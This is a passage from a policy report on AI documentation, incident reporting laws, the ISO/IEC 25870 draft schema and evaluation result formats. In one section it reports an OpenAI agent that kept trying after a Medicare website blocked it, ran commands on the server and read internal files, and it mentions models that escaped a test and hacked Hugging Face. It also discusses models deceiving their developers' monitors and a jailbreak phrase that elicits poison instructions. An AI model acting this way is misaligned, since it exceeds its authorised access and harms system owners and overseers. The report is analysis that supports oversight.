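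Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models in the same month with a different method. They used several language models to judge which of 23 subsections each model's public documents cover. Safety evaluation and critical risks count for 45 percent of the score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, and most other providers scored below 60 percent.

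xAI therefore came joint last in one study and among the leaders in the other. Both studies could be right. Wan and colleagues assessed the company across its whole supply chain, including data and labour, whereas Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety. People who measure documentation have run into the same problem as people who write it, because "complete" depends on the list of fields.

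Dataset documentation also has gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) applied a checklist to the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four sites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. The documentation most often included instructions for use, but few creators explained how they had generated the data or who would maintain it, which would help others judge the dataset.

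The most recent study, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It found that information about how people use AI had improved, but the public still couldn't tell how common serious harms were. Providers also reported environmental effects in different ways.

### Why safety claims lag behind

Safety is harder to define than a file type, which slows agreement, but this can't be the full explanation because companies also withhold facts that are easy to define. Stanford CRFM found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The EU form has fields for both, and four of those six companies have signed the code, agreeing to document for regulators information they don't publish.

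A better explanation is the difference between exchanging data and reporting on oneself, which separated health records from sustainability reports. Someone who publishes a dataset wants others to load it, and Croissant makes that easier. A laboratory that publishes its model's size helps its competitors and gains little. Laboratories publish a great deal about safety, but each chooses which measures to report.

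The theory that companies will disclose voluntarily fits the scores less well. If it held, IBM's high score would have pushed the next-best companies to reveal more, and so on down the ranking. Instead, Wan and colleagues found the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would put more pressure on companies to disclose than a competitor's high score does.

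A small core helped GeoJSON and STAC, but it didn't keep model cards uniform. The original model card was only a page or two, yet the number of different headings grew. Software depends on Croissant, so a wrong field name may stop a dataset from loading, whereas a developer who renames a section of a model card breaks nothing and may never hear about it. This is only one comparison, and dataset metadata is easier to standardize, but it suggests that a template for people to read won't stay uniform unless somebody checks it.

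A stricter law could provide the checking. American health regulators first required an interface without naming a format, then named FHIR once the industry had largely chosen it. SB 53 resembles the first step. The second would be harder for AI, because the laboratories haven't settled on a common risk scale that California could adopt.

There is also a reasonable argument for waiting to standardize ratings. Researchers are still learning how to test whether a model behaves well, and a fixed scale could lock in poor tests, much as INSPIRE's detailed rules locked agencies into ageing web services. The argument is weaker for the facts behind the ratings. For example, OpenAI had to explain after publication which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which a yes-or-no field for each test could have recorded.

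## 2020–2026: AI incident databases, legal duties and a draft international schema

System cards mostly describe how a model behaved in its developer's tests. Most records of what went wrong in use have come from public databases, which depend on news coverage and volunteers. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents to the state. Each database and law defines an incident differently, so an event can count under one but not another. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is drafting a shared list of fields for incident reports, which would standardise how people describe an incident but not which incidents they must report.

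### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and a public leaderboard of contributors encourages people to send more. The AIAAIC Repository, whose name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes cases from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds its cases by searching reputable news media. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares their definitions, which in outline are these:

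| Database | What counts as an incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Included |
| AIAAIC | An event that becomes public, takes a form such as a disruption or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Included if public |
| OECD monitor | An event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Not incidents, but the monitor also covers "hazards", conditions that may lead to an incident |

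Three hypothetical events from one month show how much the totals can differ. A nurse catches an AI system's tenfold dosing error, and the local paper reports it. A benefits chatbot gives wrong advice in five cities, and a newspaper in each city covers it. A hiring program rejects an applicant because of her age, and she reports it only to an incident database.

Suppose one database accepts near misses, lists each city separately and takes submissions from victims, and so has seven entries. Another requires actual harm, treats the chatbot's errors as one incident and relies on newspapers, so it has one entry. Neither count is wrong, and the definitions don't specify whether the chatbot caused one incident or five. *Open Problems* lists this among the field's unanswered questions.

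Totals from a single database are also hard to compare over time, because definitions change. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes an AIAAIC definition that doesn't mention harm, whereas AIAAIC's 2025 wording requires actual or potential harm. The paper also quotes an OECD definition that lacks the current references to critical infrastructure and intellectual property. A rise in entries could reflect a changed definition or more volunteers rather than more harm.

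All three databases miss incidents that nobody outside the company notices, and companies miss some too. *Open Problems* cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services that found people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

### Several taxonomies, one case

Some *taxonomies*, or sets of categories for sorting cases, classify AI incidents by cause. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail, and marks each label "known" or "potential". A causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release.

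Other taxonomies classify the harm. One from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may follow. A second, from MIT, has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

*Open Problems* argues that having several taxonomies can be useful, but that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble. Suppose police arrest the wrong person after a face recognition error. The case can be labelled "face recognition" under GMF, "unintentional, after release" under MIT's causal scheme and a human rights violation under CSET's. All three labels are right because they describe different aspects of the case. A legal definition determines whether a company must file a report, so two countries with different definitions can give the company different duties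 for the same event.

The argument about taxonomies holds if somebody applies each one to every case. The AIID hosts several, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a chart based on one taxonomy leaves out part of the record. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem between organisations. It reported that AIAAIC and the OECD had each developed their own harm taxonomy, and that AI reporting forms generally collect information that doesn't translate easily. Taxonomies also become outdated, and one based on the technology of the early 2010s would put most of today's incidents under "other".

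The argument about legal definitions is a little too strong, because a company can check an event against each law separately. But the company then pays for the legal work twice, and the two governments get totals that they can't compare or add.

### Three laws

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use the term "critical safety incident".

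An earlier version of New York's law tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it the next year, largely to match California's. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition of an incident almost word for word. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

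| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control of a model; deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test for this, that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
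| Start of the clock | The provider becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers that an incident has happened | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
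| Near misses | No | Only through the deception clause | Only through the deception clause |

The *weights* in the table are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027. Article 73 will have little effect before the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on the largest models, which covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

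The deception clause is the only part of the two state laws that covers an event before anyone is harmed. It requires developers to report a model that evades its monitors in a dangerous way. But if a model escapes its developer's control without deceiving anyone, and an engineer stops it before it injures someone, neither state requires a report. According to *Open Problems*, other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

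California and New York now share a definition but differ on when a report is due. As Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains, California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, while New York's legislators insisted on a duty that starts with reasonable belief. For example, a developer might find logs on 1 March 2027 suggesting that its model deceived its monitors in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and investigators might confirm this on 11 March. The report to New York would be due on 4 March and the one to California on 26 March. New York's deadline means the company must report before it is certain, which probably leads to more false alarms, but the law lets developers file an amended report later.

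The form itself is short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting part of the act, requires four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

Counsel Stack, a legal website that reproduces SB 53, lists the same four items for California. A developer can therefore write one report for both states. Two of the four items are free text, so officials could sort the reports by date and by internal use, but not by kind of harm or type of system unless they added those labels.

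New York can also avoid duplicate reports. If a federal rule sets equivalent or stricter requirements, the office that enforces the RAISE Act may accept compliance with that rule, provided the developer sends the office copies of its federal reports.

The public won't see the individual reports filed in either state. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's legislature and governor receive the contents, possibly with trade secrets redacted, but that the public can't obtain them through records requests. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports start a year later and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Confidentiality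 may make developers more candid, as it seems to for banks that file incident reports under FIRE, the common format for financial firms. But outsiders won't be able to check whether an incident in a state's total is already in the AIID, so the official and public counts will stay separate.

### From the OECD's 29 elements to ISO's 36

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which work like fields in a form. Longpre and colleagues count seven compulsory criteria. The OECD wanted countries to share an approach to reporting while adapting it to their own laws.

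In spring 2025, the OECD asked SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, to turn the framework into an international standard. The committee agreed, and its working group on foundational standards began the project, ISO/IEC 25870, that July. National members first saw it under BSI's title, *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The present title, "Data elements for reporting AI system incidents", is narrower.

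*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, describes a draft with 36 elements in five groups: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and "other". Incident information is the largest group and describes the harm.

The draft defines an AI incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and a note specifies that this includes near misses. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so the draft widens the meaning of "incident" as well as adding fields.

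The editor's guiding principle is *backward compatibility* with the OECD framework, meaning that records made for the older scheme should still work in the newer one. If the draft keeps all 29 OECD elements, a program can convert an OECD record by copying those values and leaving the other seven elements blank. Converting the other way is harder, because the program would have to drop seven values and classify any near miss as a hazard rather than an incident, as the OECD does. A converter that only matched field names would produce files that looked valid but counted near misses as incidents, inflating the OECD's incident count.

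According to Garris, the standard won't set criteria for when someone should report an incident, who is responsible for reporting it, or to whom. Nor will it specify who should run a reporting system or how to design one. FIRE also leaves most of these choices to national authorities. Leaving them out makes agreement easier, because SC 42's members don't have to settle a question on which the EU and California already disagree. But a government could adopt all 36 elements and still receive no reports.

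The project is at an early stage. ISO drafts pass from working draft to committee draft, draft international standard, final draft and published standard. One of Garris's slides labels the document a "Draft International Standard" but lists it at stage 20.00, the working draft. The project's official ISO page, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, also showed stage 20.00 in June 2026, with a note that the working group had prepared a draft. Even if it has since advanced a step, several rounds of comment and voting remain before the target date of 19 October 2027.

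The target date falls about six weeks before the EU's high-risk duties begin. ISO 19115, the standard for describing map datasets, took about four years, so a delay of a few months would be unsurprising. By then California and New York will have been collecting reports with their four-item forms, and developers will have built their procedures around them. Those forms may be too short to compete seriously with the ISO schema, since a company could fill them in from a fuller ISO record. But a company that has to supply only four items has little reason to collect the other 32 or so.

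Earlier proposals for shared schemas covered less ground or had nobody to adopt them:

- **Security incidents.** *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) covers only failures of security, which it defines with an existing ISO definition based on properties such as confidentiality and integrity. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice without anyone attacking it would probably fall outside its scope.
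- **Critical infrastructure.** *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* is aimed at one sector, and it is an academic proposal.
- **Mandatory reporting.** CSET proposed standard components for a compulsory template, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. It also proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Like the ISO draft, it includes near misses.

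The ISO draft overlaps most with CSET's template. Its advantage is that governments can cite an ISO standard in a law or contract, but it lacks the reporting system that CSET wanted around the template. Garris also intends the draft to work alongside existing reporting schemes, and has compared it with American and European rules for medical devices, American product safety reports, catalogues of software vulnerabilities, the EU AI Act and SB 53. A hospital could then send its usual device report and attach the details of the AI system and the harm. Replacing one scheme with another, a large obstacle to Esri's GeoServices proposal, would not be necessary.

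### The Medicare breach under each definition

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the Medicare site repeatedly blocked the agent, and it looked for other ways in.

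Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

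The table applies each definition to these facts, assuming that the law or database covers the country and the type of system.

| Definition | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes | Alleged or near harm is enough, and an agent broke into a government server |
| AIAAIC | Yes, from late September | The event had become public and could have caused harm |
| OECD | Probably a hazard, not an incident | No known injury, disruption or violation of rights; harm to property is arguable |
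| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No serious harm of any listed kind |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the agent got around the website's blocks, not its developer's controls |
| RAISE Act | No | Same definition as SB 53 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft | Yes | The event could have resulted in harm |

The OECD entry is the least certain because Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had to investigate and repair the server, and that could reasonably count as harm to property. The EU's test requires *serious* harm to property, so a modest repair would not meet it.

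If the agent had opened patients' records, the breach would probably have counted under the OECD and EU definitions, because both cover violations of rights, including privacy. It still wouldn't have counted in California or New York, because those states' laws are about catastrophe, bodily injury and deception of the developer.

SB 53 did not cover the Medicare breach or an earlier case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called the omission of the Hugging Face case a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

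A record of the breach might contain the following under the draft's five groups. The field names are descriptive, not the draft's own labels.

| Group | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative information | Who reported, and when | OpenAI, 10 September 2026 |
| Incident information | Date | 18 June in California, 19 June in Australia |
| | Event | An agent ran instructions on a public server, read internal files and wrote a test file |
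| | Harm | Unauthorised access; no evidence of access to personal information |
| | Affected organisation | Services Australia |
| AI system information | System | An internal OpenAI model, working as an agent |
| | Stage of life cycle | Training and evaluation, before any release |
| Incident analysis | Causes | A weakness in the server; an agent that kept trying after blocks; no safeguards of the kind used in public products |
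| Other | Follow-up | Forensic investigation and a government taskforce |

The prime minister dated the breach 18 June and *Information Age* dated it 19 June. Both are right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco. A database without a time zone field could list the breach twice.

The severity grade depends on whether the field covers actual or potential harm. The actual harm was minor, but the grade would be much higher if the field covers what an agent able to run instructions on a health agency's server could have done.

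Someone also has to decide how many incidents to record. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural. The attempted access to the Institute of Health and Welfare could be recorded as part of the Medicare incident or as a separate near miss.

Better fields would have done little to shorten the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and the reporting period had started on 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's.

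The email also went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. Word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the choice of mailbox. The email already described what the agent had done, what it had read and what it had not, so an ISO form would mostly have added structure. OpenAI had no duty to report promptly and no agreed office to report to, and the draft standard deliberately leaves both to governments.

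### Twelve forms for reporting a flaw

Many people who report problems with AI have found a *flaw* rather than witnessed an incident. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. For example, a researcher might discover that a certain phrase makes a chatbot explain how to make a poison.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They recorded what each system accepts, which taxonomy it uses, how many fields it has and what it does with the reports. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

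| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 |
| AIID | 7 | 19 |
| OECD | 7 | 29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE | 15 | 53 |

Researchers who report flaws want forms with few fields, while the people who receive the reports want enough detail to act on them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

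The survey also found that many AI researchers didn't know the developers' reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Only one, the AIID, gives guidance on images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal for a researcher even to hold or send.

The burden is worst for flaws that affect several companies' models, since recipients don't normally share reports with each other. If the poison phrase works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the researcher has to fill in three security forms, with at least 17 required fields in total, to alert all three companies.

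Longpre and colleagues built a common form, also called FLARE-AI, to fix this. It has six required fields. The opening questions classify the problem, and the answers determine which later fields appear, so a report has between 17 and 30 fields. The form produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. It works as a hub, much as FIRE can for banks. Its designers worked with several likely recipients, including the security centre CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face and the AIID.

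Anyone can check the survey's basic findings by opening the forms and counting the fields. Its comparison of FLARE-AI with the rest is weaker evidence, since Longpre and colleagues chose the criteria and then designed a form to meet them. Several co-authors work for organisations whose forms are in the survey, including Google and the group behind the AIID. These ties give them an interest in the outcome but also make those organisations more likely to accept the reports.

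Recipients classify reports differently, and FLARE-AI accommodates these differences rather than removing them. It collects labels for the type of flaw, the harm, the attacker's tactics and the impact. The researcher with the poison phrase therefore has to classify it in more ways than any single company would ask, but only has to do so once.

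## 2021–2026: evaluation tools, conflicting scores and shared result formats

A model's test score depends partly on the harness that ran the test and on the settings, but most published scores leave these out. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to record them, including a shared format for results from any harness. Governments have tested models together and published advice on testing, but they don't appear to share a format for their results.

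### How three programs scored one model

A harness turns each test question into a *prompt* (the text it sends to the model), collects the response, applies a scoring rule and averages the scores. Two programmers can write each step differently without either making a mistake.

MMLU, the exam-style test from the start of this report, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. In 2023 Hugging Face ranked open models with lm-eval-harness, a free harness from the research non-profit EleutherAI. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, scored far below the figure in Meta's paper. Meta's researchers had adapted code from the team that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the results of running the test with both programs and with HELM, a harness from Stanford University.

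The prompts were nearly identical. HELM and lm-eval-harness put "Question:" before the question, and lm-eval-harness also put "Choices:" before the options and left out the line naming the subject. The scoring rules differed more. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The original code took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer. HELM let the model produce any token and gave a point only if it produced the correct letter. lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text.

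The numbers below are invented, for a question whose correct answer is B:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next token is this letter | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the answer's text after the letter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the full answer | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0005 |

The model's most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 0.40. The original code ignores "The", selects B and awards a point. HELM takes "The" as the answer and awards no point. lm-eval-harness also awards no point, because it selects C, whose text has a higher probability under the model.

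Hugging Face's actual results, as percentages, included these:

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by 6.6 points under HELM and trailed it by 3.9 under lm-eval-harness. A reader who saw only the lm-eval-harness scores would conclude that Falcon was the more capable model. No fixed correction would convert one tool's scores into another's, because lm-eval-harness lowered LLaMA's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by about 7.

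Contributors to lm-eval-harness then changed its MMLU code to match the original. Older and newer versions of the harness give LLaMA 65B very different scores, so the harness's name alone isn't enough to interpret a score. In 2024 Stanford researchers reran MMLU on the major models with the same prompts and the same five worked examples per subject, but they had to make an exception to the common prompts for Claude, Anthropic's model (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024).

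The problem is larger with agents. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Batzner and colleagues compare scores on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. With a scaffold called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 percent and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2 percent. With Claude Code as the scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 percent and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent, so the scaffold determined which model scored higher.

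### What each harness saves

Harnesses also store their results differently. HELM writes separate files for each run's setup, its prompts and responses, and the score for each question. The averages go in another file, which may be missing. lm-eval-harness writes one results file and saves individual answers only if the user turns that on. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a single log that can include the agent's plan, its tools, its limits and a transcript of each attempt. The formats probably differ because their developers had different needs. For example, a test of an agent is hard to check without a transcript, but a test that compares the probabilities of four answers doesn't produce one.

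Converting between these layouts means changing values as well as field names. lm-eval-harness records whether a higher score is better, while the shared format described below records whether a lower score is better. A converter therefore has to reverse the value, or it would mark accuracy as something to minimise. Model names can also change. Inspect may store one as `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`, which the converter changes to `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` if the log identifies the exact version.

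Other differences are in the measure itself. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Programs calculate it by dividing the model's total error over the text by the text's length and taking the exponential of the result. Some measure length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A compressed version that scores 6.5 per token is worse than the original, but could appear better if the published figure for the original is per word.

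### A record in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a shared schema for evaluation results and a public database of records that use it. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the work began at a workshop in 2024 and borrowed its open design process from Croissant, the format for dataset descriptions. The project launched in February 2026.

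The shortened record below describes a test of xAI's Grok-2 model on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The settings are invented, and the other values come from an entry in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*.

```
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Arcadia Impact",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party" },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.87" },
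  "model_info": { "name": "grok-2-1212" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GAIA",
    "metric_config": { "metric_id": "accuracy",
      "lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1 },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.0385 },
    "generation_config": { "generation_args": {
      "temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 4096 } } }]
}
```

The source block shows who produced the result. Arcadia Impact ran the test itself, so the type is "evaluation_run", whereas a score copied from a paper or leaderboard would be "documentation". The organisation didn't develop the model, so it counts as a third party. The next line gives the harness and its version, details that Hugging Face staff had to work out for themselves in 2023.

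The model block can also record whether the tester reached the model through a company's online service or ran it with software on their own computers. This choice affects scores. Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's published tests and found that a small model, Pythia-6.9B, got some answers right on a reasoning test where the official records gave it a score of zero. The official answers were empty because each had begun with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop. The official run had apparently used an outside hosting company, while the new one used software on the researchers' own machines.

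The settings include *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum length of a response. A model that reasons at length may reach that limit before giving its answer and get no point.

The results block holds the score and the information needed to interpret it, such as its range and whether higher is better. The schema also has an optional field for the number of questions. This matters because a score of 0.0385 could mean one correct answer in 26 or five in 130, and the result from 26 questions is much less certain.

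Individual answers go in a separate, optional file with one line per question. Each line can hold the prompt, the response, the correct answer and the score, along with tool calls if the test involved an agent. It can also hold a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text of the question and its correct answer, so that any change to the text changes the code. In one of HELM's tests, on matching product descriptions, the official and repeated runs both had questions numbered 1 to 1,000, but none of the hashes matched. A newer version of a data-processing library had sorted the rows differently, so the same procedure had selected different product pairs, and comparing the runs by question number would have matched unrelated questions.

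Batzner and colleagues made 42 such comparisons, from three models and 14 tests, and the questions matched in 39. In those 39, the scores agreed completely on some tests and less on others. On a test of factual knowledge, where the settings allow random variation, about 92 percent of the scores agreed, which is roughly what chance would produce. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, two runs agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 92 percent when *p* is 0.04.

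### Few required fields and permanent records

A record must include the source, the harness, the model, at least one result and some identifying details. Most other fields, including temperature and the number of questions, are optional. The designers admitted a field to the main schema only if at least one existing harness or publication reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. Other information can go in a general section, much as STAC, the catalogue format for satellite images, kept its core small and put the rest in extensions.

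A stricter schema would have excluded most existing results, but under the current one many records lack the information the project was created to collect. Batzner and colleagues found that about 99 percent of results had no known online service or hosting company. Because a few sources supply most of the records, the researchers also averaged across the 31 reporting formats, and found that 27 percent of records named the service and 23 percent gave the temperature. Even the required harness field can contain "unknown", so another contributor could submit a score for LLaMA 65B without any information to explain why it differs from the others.

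The converters usually leave missing information missing, but not always. When lm-eval-harness saves no numeric score for a question, the converter for its logs records a score of 0 and marks the answer wrong. A program that reads the file then can't distinguish a wrong answer from a missing score. In a safety test that counts answers in which a model helped with a weapon, a 0 for a missing score would make the model look safer than the evidence shows.

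Nobody can edit a record after the project has accepted it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the old one gets a link to it. If the original data was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted but leave it in place so anyone who used it can still check their work. If a developer disputes a score, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit another, but they don't decide which of two sound runs is right. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay in the database, each with its harness.

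### Governance, scale and adoption

Anyone can submit records or suggest changes to the schema. The maintainers, who are contributors the community has accepted into the role, try to decide by consensus. If that fails, they decide by majority and record the dissent. No formal standards body has approved the schema, which was still at version 0.2.2 in July 2026.

That month, a review of the schema had 79 open comments and none resolved, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*. Many were about what parts of the schema mean. A contributor complained that an average over a whole set of tests looks the same as the result of a single test, so a program has to guess which it is. Several questioned the field for the evaluator's relationship to the model, and a separate complaint that the field was used inconsistently was still open. Descriptions of the field's permitted values also differ.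 Batzner and colleagues list "self", for the people who contributed the record, as the third option after first party and third party, while a later paper from the same coalition lists "collaborative" instead. A company that tests its own model with help from a university might choose any of these.

By 4 May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. The model count is too high because the database counts some models twice under different spellings, such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which are both on its list of the most tested models with about 600 results each. About 71 percent of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers. The size of the database therefore shows that the coalition can collect published scores, but it is much weaker evidence that laboratories have adopted the format. The list of sources includes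 Google DeepMind, with 108 results, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The best argument for contributing is that it saves the cost of rerunning tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the collected tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on model prices. The real cost is probably higher, because the estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per test and leaves out agents, which are far more expensive to test.

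There are some signs of use outside the project. Hugging Face launched its own format for scores, Community Evals, in the same month as Every Eval Ever. It requires only the dataset, the task and the score, and displays the result on the model's page. Instead of competing for the same users, the EvalEval Coalition built a converter, described in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, that writes the short version and adds a link to the full record. The converter supports four tests so far and flags any score that conflicts with one already on the page. Developers of Drupal, free software for building websites, have also proposed the Every Eval Ever schema as the common result format for four of their AI projects, but left the decision open.

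Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the schema works best for text tests of a single model. It only partly supports images, human preference ratings and tests with several agents. Its usefulness also depends on adoption, since a converter can't recover settings that the tester never published.

### What published scores leave out

The database can also be used to measure how much information is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a report should contain. They then combined records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of tests and models to build a website with a page for each model and test. The sample had 5,816 models, 635 tests and 101,955 results, with English tests and the largest models overrepresented.

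A card traces each score to its exact source. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH to the model's accuracy on a particular 500-question version of the test, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. This at least partly addresses the complaint that average scores and single-test scores look alike.

| What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
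| – no maximum answer length | 95.6% |
| – no temperature | 93.9% |
| Tests of agents that omit the plan and limits of the run | 100% |
| Median share of the 28 documentation fields completed per test | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and test that only one party reported | 98.2% |

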